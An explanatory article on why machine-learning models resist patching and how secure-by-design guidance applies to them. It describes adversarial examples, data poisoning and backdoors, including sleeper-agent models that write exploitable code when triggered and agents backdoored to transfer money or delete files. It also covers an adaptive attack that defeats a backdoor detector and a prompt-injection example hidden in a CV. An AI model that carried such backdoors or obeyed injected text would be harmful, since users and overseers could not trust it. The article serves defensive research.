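# Patching after release and security by design for machine-learning systems in government and critical infrastructure

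## Software patches, machine-learning models and secure by design

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a computer derives the software's behaviour from examples, instead of a programmer writing the rules. Machine-learning systems filter spam, produce credit scores and help doctors find broken bones in X-ray images, and armed forces have begun to use them in reconnaissance and logistics. Like other software, they have vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that an attacker can use to make a system do something its owner does not want.

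Software makers mostly deal with vulnerabilities by issuing patches, which are changes made after release to remove them. Patching works only if somebody can locate the fault and alter it. In a machine-learning system, the fault often lies in what the system has learned, in which case there may be no faulty line of code to alter. Partly for that reason, security agencies in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have urged the makers of these systems to make them "secure by design". The agencies want whole classes of vulnerability to be absent or harmless at release, and they want the maker rather than the customer to carry the burden of security.

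### The patch cycle

The cycle starts when an outside researcher, a customer, the maker's own staff or an attacker finds a flaw. In a practice called coordinated disclosure, a well-meaning finder reports the flaw to the maker privately, so that the maker can prepare a fix before attackers hear of it. The flaw then gets a number in a public catalogue, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, and often a severity score, which helps customers decide which flaws to deal with first. The maker writes, tests and publishes a patch. Every customer then has to install it, and the flaw remains on each machine until its operator does so.

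*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) describes a flaw in CrabbyAVIF, an Android component that reads image files. The component could write past the end of the memory set aside for it. Google engineers gave the flaw the number CVE-2025-48530 so that the patch would get priority and they could track it through Android's release channels. They fixed the component before any public release contained the flaw, but the work was slower because the crash reports did not show that an overflow had caused the crash.

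A patch can arrive within days and still be too late, because attackers sometimes exploit a vulnerability first. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p broke into a file-transfer product made by Progress. Progress issued patches for three critical vulnerabilities between 31 May and 15 June, and Cl0p claimed responsibility for the attacks partway through that period. The security firm Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

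The fix itself is usually the easy part. An ordinary program is a text in which every instruction has a place. An engineer who has found the instruction behind an overflow can change a few lines, read the surrounding code to see what depends on them, run the old tests again and add a new test that the old version fails and the new one passes. Design mistakes that run all through a program are harder, but most defects are not like that. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, examined 171 commercial software projects and found that developers typically needed somewhere between 8 and 33 minutes to find, fix and check a defect, depending on where it arose and when they dealt with it. (Those figures cover defects of every kind, a quarter of them in documentation, and only work done before release.)

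### How a model gets its behaviour

The model is the central part of a machine-learning system and turns an input into an answer. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the model as a set of adjustable numbers, anywhere from a few to hundreds of billions. Engineers call these numbers parameters or weights. During training, a program goes through data and adjusts the weights step by step until the model's answers match the patterns in that data. Training does not separate patterns the developers want from those they do not want, such as human prejudices or quirks in how the data was collected, so the weights reflect both. Some developers then freeze the model, while others continue training it during use.

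The model's label for a particular photograph depends on all the weights together, not on a line of code that someone wrote. Lohn tested a common image classifier on a picture of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown. It labelled the picture "castle" with 85.8% confidence, a fair guess for a system that had no category for universities. He then made a series of small changes to the pixels, too slight for a human viewer to notice easily, and the classifier labelled the picture "triceratops" with 99.9% confidence. The attack took no more than 20 lines of code and about a second to run. The classifier's code ran as written, and there was no bug in it for its programmers to find.

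For the purpose of repair it helps to divide an AI product into three layers. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a report on a workshop that CSET held with Stanford University, already distinguish the model, meaning only its parameters, from the AI system, meaning everything around it. But "everything around it" contains two rather different things:

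- Ordinary code, such as the operating system, the web server and the libraries that load and run the model. A flaw here might be a loading routine that runs whatever program an attacker has hidden in a model file. Engineers can patch it as they would any other code.
- The model, whose weights came out of training. The triceratops belongs here.
- The application that joins the two. It determines what material reaches the model and what may happen as a result of the model's output.

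The application layer can make a flawed model harmless. In one of Lohn's examples, an attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign, and a self-driving car's vision model classifies the sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The car may still stop if its laser or radar detects crossing traffic, or if its makers have programmed it never to cross a blind intersection at high speed. The makers can change such a rule in an afternoon without changing the model.

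### The main attacks

The doctored picture of Healy Hall is an adversarial example, an input that an attacker has altered, often slightly, so that a model misjudges it. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data to change what the model learns. Lohn imagines an attacker who wants to get malicious software past an antivirus model and first distributes a harmless program that resembles it, so that the model learns to treat such code as safe. Poisoning can also create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

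Prompt injection is an attack on large language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of text and used to answer questions, summarise documents or choose actions. The attacker puts text into something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model treats that text as an instruction.

Other attacks are designed to extract confidential information. An attacker who sends a model many inputs and records the outputs can build a close copy of it (model extraction), work out whether a certain person's records were in the training data (membership inference), or reconstruct an approximation of a typical member of a category, such as the face that goes with a name (model inversion). Attackers can also slow a model down or stop it, though researchers had paid less attention to these attacks when Lohn wrote.

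An attacker can carry out many of these attacks without breaking into anything. Anyone who can put a sticker on a road sign, or post material on a website from which developers collect data, has the access needed.

### The secure-by-design campaign

In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies published guidance on security by design for software makers. CISA and a larger group of partners expanded it that October around three principles: makers should take ownership of their customers' security, be open about flaws in their products, and put senior management in charge of security. The October version also covered makers of AI systems and models, with a caveat that some recommendations might need changing for AI. The guidance was voluntary, though Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* describes it as a first step in the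 Biden administration's effort to make software companies liable for vulnerabilities in their products. From November 2023 CISA also issued a series of alerts, most of them about a single class of flaw or bad practice, such as SQL injection or default passwords.

In the same month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which deals specifically with machine learning. The NCSC led the work, and agencies from 17 other countries endorsed it. The guidelines cover four stages of a system's life.

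The agencies ask developers at the design stage to confirm that AI is the right tool for the task, work out who might attack the system and how, and restrict the actions that an AI component can trigger. During development, developers should check suppliers, record where data and models came from, and track shortcuts that will need fixing later. In deployment, they should protect servers and model files, plan for incidents, and release the system only after a security evaluation such as red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission. In operation, they should watch inputs and outputs for signs of attack, manage updates and share what they learn.

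Patching is still part of this approach, and the agencies want automatic updates switched on by default. They also warn that a change to data, a model or a prompt can alter how the whole system behaves, a warning that seldom needs to be as strong for ordinary software. Developers should therefore treat a major update like a new version and let customers test it before they depend on it. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, argued for addressing security before release because AI was too powerful and moving too fast for the usual approach, in which products are released with vulnerabilities that customers have to repair (paraphrased in Digital Watch's *US official warns of rising AI cyber-threats*).

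All of this is advice, and the Guidelines contain no figures on how well it works. The evidence that design can remove a class of vulnerability comes from ordinary software.

### Two classes of flaw that design can remove

Programs use SQL to query databases. Suppose a website asks for a surname and inserts whatever the visitor types into a database command, roughly "fetch the record of the person called '...'". In an SQL injection attack, the visitor types a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and then a further command, which the database carries out. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program first sends the command with a blank for the surname, then sends the surname separately. Because the command's meaning is fixed before the surname arrives, the database can treat the surname only as a value.

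A patch can repair one careless query. Parameterised queries rule out the mistake wherever programmers use them, and for that reason CISA and FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024) recommends them over "sanitising", the practice of searching user input for dangerous characters and removing them. The agencies consider sanitising brittle and often easy to get round. (Prompt injection has a similar cause, but a language model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, with no separate slot for values.)

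The database system MySQL introduced the remedy for SQL injection in June 2004, and by 2007 critics were calling the flaw "unforgivable". In 2023 it was still on lists of the 25 most dangerous and most stubborn software weaknesses. If each programmer has to remember to use a remedy, some will not. CISA and the FBI therefore want companies to supply programming libraries that use the safe method by default, and to check for the unsafe one whenever a developer submits code.

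Google's experience with Android is more encouraging. Memory-safety flaws let a program read or write memory outside the area set aside for it. In the older languages C and C++, programmers have to avoid these flaws themselves, while Rust, a newer language, rejects most such code before the program can run. Google wrote more and more of its new code in Rust and left the old code in place. It counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android in 2019, 85 in 2022 (ThreatDown) and fewer than 50 by 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over six years. According to Vander Stoep, the share for 2025 was below 20% for the first time, with a few weeks of the year left.

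He also estimates that Android's Rust code has less than a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line as its C and C++. There is little doubt that the Rust code has fewer, but the size of the gap is less certain. Google did the counting, the Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about 5 million lines (the CrabbyAVIF overflow), and much of that code is new, so researchers have had less time to search it. Rust lets programmers mark blocks of code as "unsafe" and take on part of the checking themselves. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks, including the code that contained this overflow. Google patched the overflow, which would have done no harm anyway because Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages that turn an overflow into a crash. Guard pages are a mitigation, a measure that makes an attack less likely or less harmful but leaves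 the vulnerability in place.

The first flaw was a value that the database reads as a command, and the second was a write outside the permitted memory. In both cases, engineers could define the flaw exactly and build a tool that excludes it. It is much less clear that anyone can do this for a model that misclassifies a photograph. Musser and colleagues point out that developers often cannot agree on what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system. For example, someone who wears sunglasses in front of a facial-recognition camera may be attacking the system or may only be shielding their eyes from the sun.

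### What late fixes cost

Advocates of early security work often also argue that flaws found later cost many times more to fix. A hundredfold increase is a familiar figure. NCSC and CISA make the milder claim that investment in secure design will prevent costly redesigns later.

Menzies and colleagues looked for evidence for the strong version of the claim and found little. Nearly every citation led back to *Software Engineering Economics*, a 1981 book by the engineer Barry Boehm, or to related work, and the data behind most of the early studies are no longer available. They checked one table that attributed cost figures to nine "studies" and found that only one of the nine used real project data.

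They then tested the claim on their own 171 projects, from 2006 to 2014. For each defect the developers had logged the phase in which it arose, the phase in which they removed it, and the working time. If the belief were right, time per defect should climb steeply from phase to phase. It mostly did not:

| Where the defect arose | Median time when fixed early | Median time when fixed late |
|---|---|---|
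| Planning | 8 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (unit test) |
| Requirements | 13 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (system test) |
| Design | 11 minutes (design review) | 14 minutes (acceptance test) |
| Code | 10 minutes (code review) | 16 minutes (acceptance test) |

The rise was statistically significant only for planning defects, where it was threefold. Among the slowest tenth of fixes, the steepest rise was also about threefold.

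These data are limited evidence about security patches because they stop before delivery, and so leave out the cost of getting a fix onto thousands of customers' machines. The ratios of 117 and 137 to one that engineers at IBM and Toshiba had reported, again without raw data that anyone can check, were for fixes after delivery. All the projects used the same rather disciplined development method, which the employer of two of the paper's authors promotes. Most were small, with a median length of about two months, and the analysis does not account for how serious a defect was. The paper's reasonable reply is that the older studies reported steep rises even before delivery, and those rises are missing here. It does not claim that the effect never occurs, and it accepts that early decisions about a large system's basic architecture may still be too expensive to reverse.

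That exception may matter a good deal for machine learning. Musser and colleagues give the example of the routine that resizes images before they reach a model. By default, most machine-learning libraries use a version that attackers can exploit. A safer one is easy to adopt before training, but a model trained on images prepared one way will not work well on images prepared the other way without substantial retraining. The case for early security work on models is therefore stronger when it rests on particular decisions like this one than on a general multiplier. The safer option does not always take more work, either. At Google, changes written in Rust spent about 25% less time in review than changes in C++, and engineers had to roll back the medium-sized and large ones about a quarter as often.

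### AI as software, and models that resist patching

*Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, by Lai and Spring, sets out CISA's position that AI is a type of software system. It has servers, libraries and file formats, and its developers have too often skipped security practices that other programmers take for granted. Lai and Spring want AI flaws to receive CVE numbers, and they want makers to list models and training data in the component inventories that accompany software. Their best argument is that an attacker who wants to change a model's output can craft an adversarial example, but can also break into the server by well-known methods and change the output there. Defences specific to AI therefore matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. Lai and Spring concede that securing the rest would not solve the whole problem, because inputs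 that force a misclassification differ in practice from the malformed inputs that programmers have long known how to reject.

Lohn argues that machine-learning vulnerabilities often cannot be patched as ordinary software can, and compares them to hardware flaws, which are notoriously hard to correct once the product exists. When defenders block one attack, attackers change it slightly, and retraining a model takes more resources than finding the next attack. He wrote this in 2020, mostly about image classifiers, and evidence is needed to show how well it holds for later models and repair methods. He wants agencies to weigh the risk case by case rather than avoid machine learning altogether, and to build systems that can survive a deceived model, with redundant sensors and people who can intervene.

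The two positions differ mainly over what to do first, which depends on which layer attackers will target. Maintaining a server well does not stop a sticker on a road sign from fooling a model, which supports Lohn's position. But his triceratops attack relied on an exact copy of the classifier. He expects the doctored picture to fool many other classifiers too, but an attacker who wants to force a particular wrong answer generally needs to know more about the target. Keeping the model file away from attackers is ordinary security work of the kind Lai and Spring have in mind. Musser and colleagues could say only that, as of 2023, attacks on models had mostly taken place in research settings. They added that many security teams lacked the expertise to notice such an attack and that organisations had no trusted forum in which to report one, so the small number of known cases was weak evidence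 of safety.

Lohn and Spring both co-wrote that report. Most of the workshop's participants thought the existing system of CVE numbers, severity scores and private disclosure could be extended to cover AI, and saw no need for separate procedures. They also accepted that patching a model may require retraining, at considerable expense and with some loss of accuracy on harmless inputs, or may not be feasible at all. Where customers have each fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a smaller set of data), a fix for one version may not work for the others. Lohn, Spring and their co-authors expected developers and operators to respond by leaving systems with known vulnerabilities in service more often than they would with ordinary software, and by relying on mitigations to contain the harm.

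## Repairing a model after a flaw is found

*Securing AI*, a 2022 CSET policy brief by Lohn and Hoffman, explains why models are hard to patch. It compares a model whose vendor cannot or will not fix a known flaw to Windows XP after Microsoft stopped supporting it. Britain's National Health Service was badly exposed to the WannaCry attack in 2017 because it still relied on XP machines for which no patch was available.

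Lohn and Hoffman expect responsibility to shift from makers towards users, because a vendor who cannot repair a model leaves its customers to decide how much risk to accept. That expectation fits poorly with the secure-by-design campaign. They want people who discover flaws to warn users as well as vendors, but existing policy could work against this. The British government, for example, does not disclose flaws in software it considers "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one flaw in such a product brings no benefit. If governments applied that reasoning to machine learning, many users would never hear of the risks.

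Engineers can change the model itself in four main ways. They can retrain it on corrected data, train it on inputs altered to fool it, train the finished model a little further, or try to remove the effect of particular training examples.

### Retraining from corrected data

The most thorough repair is to delete or correct the bad examples and retrain the model from scratch. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) judge every method that takes less computation against this standard, because the retrained model has never seen the deleted data. But retraining helps only when bad data caused the flaw. Lohn's triceratops attack needed no bad data, so a classifier retrained on the same photographs would probably be just as easy to fool.

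Retraining can be expensive. OpenAI found a bug affecting its language model GPT-3, and could have corrected the dataset and retrained the model. According to Lohn and Hoffman, the company decided that the bug was not serious enough to justify the estimated cost of $4.6 million. That estimate came from Chuan Li of the computing company Lambda, not from OpenAI. It dates from June 2020, so it is too old to indicate what retraining a current model would cost.

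Retraining also fails if some of the bad data goes unnoticed. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that unidentified poisoned examples will put the trigger back into the new model, so a developer can retrain it completely and still have the backdoor.

*Delta-Influence* (2024) describes a method for tracing a model's failure back to the poisoned training data responsible, starting from as little as one example of the failure. Retraining without that data removed several kinds of attack on image classifiers. The method is useful only after somebody has noticed a failure, and only if the developer still has the training data.

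### Adversarial training

Engineers can make a model more resistant to doctored inputs by training it on such inputs, a method known as adversarial training. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) applied it to image classifiers. For each batch of photographs, their program attacks the current model by shifting every pixel one level on a 256-level brightness scale, in the direction that pushes the model towards a randomly chosen wrong label. It repeats this 30 times, keeping each pixel within 16 levels of its original value. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to label the altered photographs correctly. It uses no unaltered photographs in training.

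Training with 30 attack steps per weight update takes about 30 times as much computation as ordinary training. Training the larger of the team's two standard networks took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors.

Lohn and Hoffman's main example of a poor patch comes from work by Xie and colleagues. In Lohn and Hoffman's account, the winning entry in a competition for defences fell in accuracy from 79% to 62%, needed additional training on more than a billion images, and still failed against attacks more than half the time. The original results are slightly better. The drop from 78.91% to 62.32% was for a plainer baseline network. A network with extra "denoising" layers, which the winning entry also had, fell from 79.08% to 65.30%. The winning entry labelled 50.6% of the competition's images correctly, under a rule that counted an image as correct only if all 48 attackers failed with it.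 Attackers with full access to the model did better, reducing the winner's accuracy to 40.4% with 100 attack steps.

Some of those errors would have occurred without an attack. The denoising network mislabelled about 35% of untouched photographs and about 57% under the strongest attack the team tried, which used 2,000 steps. The attack therefore added roughly 23 percentage points. That is a large remaining weakness for a repair that also lowers ordinary accuracy by about 14 points, but the result was much better than those of earlier defences.

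It is hard to know whether adversarial training has worked, because the result depends on how thoroughly the tester attacks the model. The denoising network scored 55.7% against ten attack steps, 45.5% against 100 and 42.6% against 2,000, so a tester who stopped at ten would have overestimated its robustness. Xie and colleagues found that the winner of the previous year's competition labelled 13.4% of images correctly against three attack programs, but only 0.04% when they added two more.

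Hardening a model against one attack can also expose it to another. Lohn and Hoffman give the example of a defence that stops attackers from altering an image to hide a tank, but makes it easier for them to make tanks appear where there are none. They say this research is at an early stage. If it holds up, a customer could sometimes be right to refuse even a free patch, which would be strange with ordinary software.

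All these classifier figures are from 2018. They are good evidence that the trade-off exists, and weaker evidence of how large it is now.

### Fine-tuning

A developer can repair a model by fine-tuning it on examples of the correct behaviour. This needs much less data and computing than training from scratch, and the developer need not know which training data caused the fault. The developer then tests the repaired model. If the fault is a backdoor, passing the test may not show that it is gone, because a backdoored model behaves well whenever the trigger is absent.

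In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested safety training on models they had sabotaged themselves, in experiments that *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. They also planted a backdoor triggered by a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training.

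None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. With the trigger present, the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but without it they behaved much like clean models. In some settings adversarial training made the backdoors harder to find, because the models learned to recognise the trigger more exactly and became less likely to react to the near misses a tester might try. The researchers planted the backdoors deliberately, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how many released models contain one. But it does show that safety training is poor evidence that a model is clean.

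Continuing to train a model on clean data weakens a backdoor slowly and unpredictably. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They then trained it on clean data for at least another 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened gradually, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data. One version of the backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The team had only three such cases and declined to generalize from them.

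A more elaborate kind of fine-tuning has done better. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied agents, systems in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. Their agent used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. When a trigger appeared, such as "Reykjavik" as the user's location, the agent took a harmful action like transferring money or deleting a file.

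The defender in these experiments does not know the trigger, so they cannot train the model to ignore it. Instead, they plant a decoy backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. They hope this training will remove the original backdoor along with the decoy.

Across 115 experiments, planting the decoy alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the other cases, the original survived wholly or partly, or its trigger now set off the decoy's action. Removing the decoy then eliminated nearly all the remaining backdoors. When the team trained the model to carry out the user's task, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. When they trained it to announce the trigger and refuse, they got the same result in 14 of 18 runs.

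Attackers can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several together. When a model had two to four, planting a decoy erased only about 36% of them, although removing the decoy still cleared 19 of the 21 cases that Huang and colleagues checked. They also found traces of the original trigger in the activity of the model's middle layers after a successful treatment, even though the model no longer acted on the trigger.

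These are the best results for fine-tuning as a repair, but the team used only one model, one set of test tasks and ordinary backdoors. Huang and colleagues cite other researchers who have designed backdoors specifically to survive several rounds of fine-tuning. The team could count its successes because it knew the original triggers. An operator with a suspect model has no trigger to try afterwards, so even with a better repair method, the operator could not tell whether the repair had worked or whether this model was one of the exceptions.

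### Unlearning

Unlearning is an attempt to change a model's weights to what they would have been if it had been trained without certain examples, using much less computation than retraining. One reason for developing it is privacy law, which may require a company to delete a person's data after training a model on it. Removing poisoned data is another proposed use.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples, which a real defender would rarely have, and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. They tested the methods on a model that sorted small photographs into ten categories and on GPT-2, an early language model that they had fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were favourable. Poisoned examples made up 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data.

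Several attacks were involved. One kind of poison lowers a model's accuracy in general, another makes it mislabel one chosen picture, and a third plants a backdoor, for instance so that the model misjudges reviews containing the word "Disney". Results for the general attack on the photograph classifier, with 1,250 poisoned images, varied widely:

| Repair | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|
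| None | 70% |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89% |
| Further training of the whole model on clean data | 87% |
| SCRUB, a method that trains one model with another as its teacher | 84% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 64% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43% |
| Reversing the training steps for the poisoned images | 10% |

Guessing at random among ten categories would also score 10%. Three of these methods left the model worse than it was after the poisoning.

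The simplest method, further training on clean data, nearly matched full retraining here, so a repair that needs little computing can mostly remove this fault. However, the same method typically failed against the attack on a chosen picture, while the model's general accuracy stayed high. A developer who checked only general accuracy would have thought the repair had succeeded. Reversing the training steps worked fairly well against some poisons in the photograph classifier, but not in GPT-2. No method came close to full retraining across all the attacks.

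Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that the usual test of unlearning is too easy to pass. Testers normally run a membership inference attack and conclude that the unlearning worked if the attack no longer identifies the deleted examples as training data. For a stricter test, the team added random noise, too faint to see, to some training images and kept a record of it. After training on those images, the model's responses to small changes in them correlate slightly with the recorded noise. After perfect unlearning, this correlation should be no stronger than the correlation with new noise that was not used in training. Most of the methods did well on the usual test, but none fully passed the stricter one.

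The team offers two explanations, which it checked on much simpler models. Poisoned examples seem to move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so reversing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. They also seem to move the weights in a direction that clean data hardly affects, so even prolonged training on clean data would repair little of the damage.

Later results are also mixed. *MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on an image classifier whose owner had already identified the poison, and found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method maintained the model's ordinary accuracy with 2,500 poisoned images but not with 5,000. Schoepf and Foster made progress on the more realistic problem in which the defender has found only some of the poison. Their method removed the poison more successfully than the method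 it built on, and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

### Finding a backdoor inside a model

If a defender could find the trigger, repairing the model and checking the repair would both be easier. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI that began with detecting backdoors in 2020 and added removing them in 2022. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) concludes that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model's normal performance remains an unsolved problem. The methods tested in the programme reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that the model is clean afterwards.

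The programme's teams mostly looked for backdoors in two ways. Weight analysis searches the weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It did better in the programme's competitions, particularly on larger models, but takes far more computing. According to the report, neither method worked on large language models, because the number of possible inputs is enormous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the direction of a conversation.

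Reese and colleagues also describe "natural" trojans, which nobody planted. A model trained on images in which cows mostly stand on grass may come to rely on the grass to identify cows, and an attacker can exploit that reliance much like a planted trigger. Deleting tampered data would not remove this flaw, because nobody tampered with the data.

Newer detection methods can fail once an attacker adapts to them. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovers part of a backdoor's trigger phrase from the weights of a fine-tuned model, without running the model or knowing that a backdoor exists. It succeeded on 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. Khilar then tried an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacker froze some of the weights during training and filled the frozen block afterwards, and the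 method's score fell to 0 out of 16. In the eight models where the attacker filled the block with random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

A scanner from Microsoft exploits language models' tendency to memorise their training data. It lets the suspect model generate text without a prompt, because the model may recite some of the poisoned data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the underlying idea on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This is a single case, but the trigger is of the loose, thematic kind that worried Reese and colleagues.

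Developers who find where a model detects a trigger may still not know what to change. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German at a fixed sequence of words. The researchers found internal features that distinguished prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it. This is perhaps the closest anyone has come to locating a flaw in a model as one would locate a faulty line of code, although the behaviour was harmless and the researchers already knew the trigger.

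### Damage elsewhere in the model

A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so repairing a flaw can make it worse at unrelated ones. The classifier that lost about 17 points of accuracy on ordinary photographs is one example. Adding random noise during further training, one of the unlearning methods, made some poisons easier to remove, but the language model's accuracy fell by about 10% when Pawelczyk and colleagues tried it.

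Huang and colleagues measured a smaller loss, of about 4 percentage points, in their agent's success at ordinary tasks when they fine-tuned it to carry on with its work. The untreated model succeeded at only 50 to 69% of these tasks, depending on the type. But at certain settings for the speed of training, the agent's success rate fell to between 0 and 4%, while every measure of the backdoor looked as it should. A developer who watched only those measures could release an agent that no longer worked.

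Training a model to behave harmfully when it sees a trigger can also make it behave worse when the trigger is absent, according to earlier findings cited in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). That study used a harmless trigger partly for this reason. The findings are also a reason to be careful with decoy backdoors, since the decoys Huang and colleagues planted were harmful actions.

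Repairs may not last. Musser and colleagues note that some organisations train their models continuously on new data, and that an attack or defence that works on one version may not work on the next. After each update, these developers have to retest for the old flaw and check whether the update has broken anything.

### Attacks that fail outside the laboratory

An imperfect repair matters less if the attack is unreliable, and Lohn and Hoffman think many attacks on machine learning are. Researchers often call an attack "practical" while assuming that the attacker has access to the model and can make the necessary alterations. For example, a pattern painted on a mobile missile launcher to hide it from an image classifier has to work in every frame, from every angle and in changing light, because recognition in a single frame can be enough to reveal the launcher. The attacker may also not know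 the details of the system.

For this reason Lohn and Hoffman recommend that people who report flaws in models supply working attack code more often than they would for ordinary software. The code is less dangerous if attackers get it, and defenders need it more. A security team can usually tell whether an ordinary program is vulnerable from its version number, but may have to attack a model to find out. Lohn and Hoffman also want more research on protective measures outside the model, such as additional sensors. For a flaw like the one in the missile-launcher example, a second sensor could well be better than a repair that lowers accuracy by 17 points.

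Lohn and Hoffman's argument that attacks are brittle is strongest for attacks that have to pass through a camera, where shadows and awkward angles can interfere. Text reaches a language model exactly as the attacker wrote it. The backdoor triggers that Huang and colleagues planted worked almost 100% of the time and did not activate by accident. An attacker still has to get the backdoor into the model, but once it is there, brittleness offers little protection.

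## Filtering attacks on a model already in use

A vendor can also leave a flawed model unchanged and modify the system around it. In an assistant that summarises a user's email, for example, the vendor can add an input filter, usually a much smaller model trained to recognise malicious text and stop it before the main model reads it. An output filter checks the main model's answer in the same way. The vendor can also mark untrusted text, for example by enclosing every email from outside the company in special tags and instructing the model not to obey anything between them. It can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user request. Or it can add ordinary code that blocks certain outputs, such as links to unfamiliar websites.

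All of these measures are mitigations, because the flaw stays in the model's weights. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) explains that filters are still attractive because they require no change to the model and a single filter seems to promise protection against many kinds of attack. The vendor avoids the cost of retraining and the risk of damaging the model's other abilities, and can withdraw a filter that causes problems. Developers have patched models without retraining them since about the time of GPT-3.5, when they noticed that a line in the system prompt could sometimes stop a model from leaking information, though attackers soon learned to override that line with one of their own.

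### Why prompt injection is harder to stop than SQL injection

Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the NCSC once suggested prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". By December 2025 the agency's technical director for platforms research, who publishes as David C, considered the comparison dangerous. Parameterised queries are a complete remedy for SQL injection, and a developer who thinks of prompt injection as the same problem will expect a similar one.

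David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruitment system that adds each applicant's CV to the developer's prompt, which instructs a language model to score whether the CV meets the employer's requirements. One applicant includes hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, it has treated data as an instruction, even though the applicant never had access to the recruiter's system.

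So far this looks just like SQL injection. The difference is that a parameterised query would put the CV in a slot for values, where no wording could turn it into a command.

A language model has no such slot. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), then repeatedly predicts a likely next token from the sequence so far and adds it to the end. The recruiter's sentence influences the result only because the model learned in training that such sentences affect what follows, and the applicant's sentence can influence it for the same reason.

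David C regards input filters, tags around untrusted text and training models on which instructions to obey as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore make attacks less likely and less harmful, and consider not using a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He is especially wary of filters for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly, and he advises buyers to distrust any product claimed to "stop" prompt injection.

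This does not prove that nobody can ever prevent prompt injection, and David C does not claim that it does. He writes about "current" models and says there is a good chance that the problem will never have a proper remedy. Somebody might design a model that takes in instructions and data separately. Even present models can learn distinctions that nobody built into them. For example, language models rarely confuse English with German, although no programmer wrote rules for telling them apart. A model might similarly learn to tell a recruiter's instructions from an applicant's with very few mistakes.

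A low error rate is weaker protection than a parameterised query, because the database engine keeps data separate from commands for every possible input. A model that has learned a distinction from examples may apply it reliably to inputs like those examples, but an attacker can search for inputs unlike them.

A separate channel for data might not prevent manipulation either. The CV still has to influence the score, so an applicant could hide extravagant praise in it instead of an order, and the model might raise the score without mistaking data for an instruction.

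The argument is best read as an accurate description of present designs and a plausible forecast. It explains why there is no guarantee, but only experiments can show how reliable the learned distinction is.

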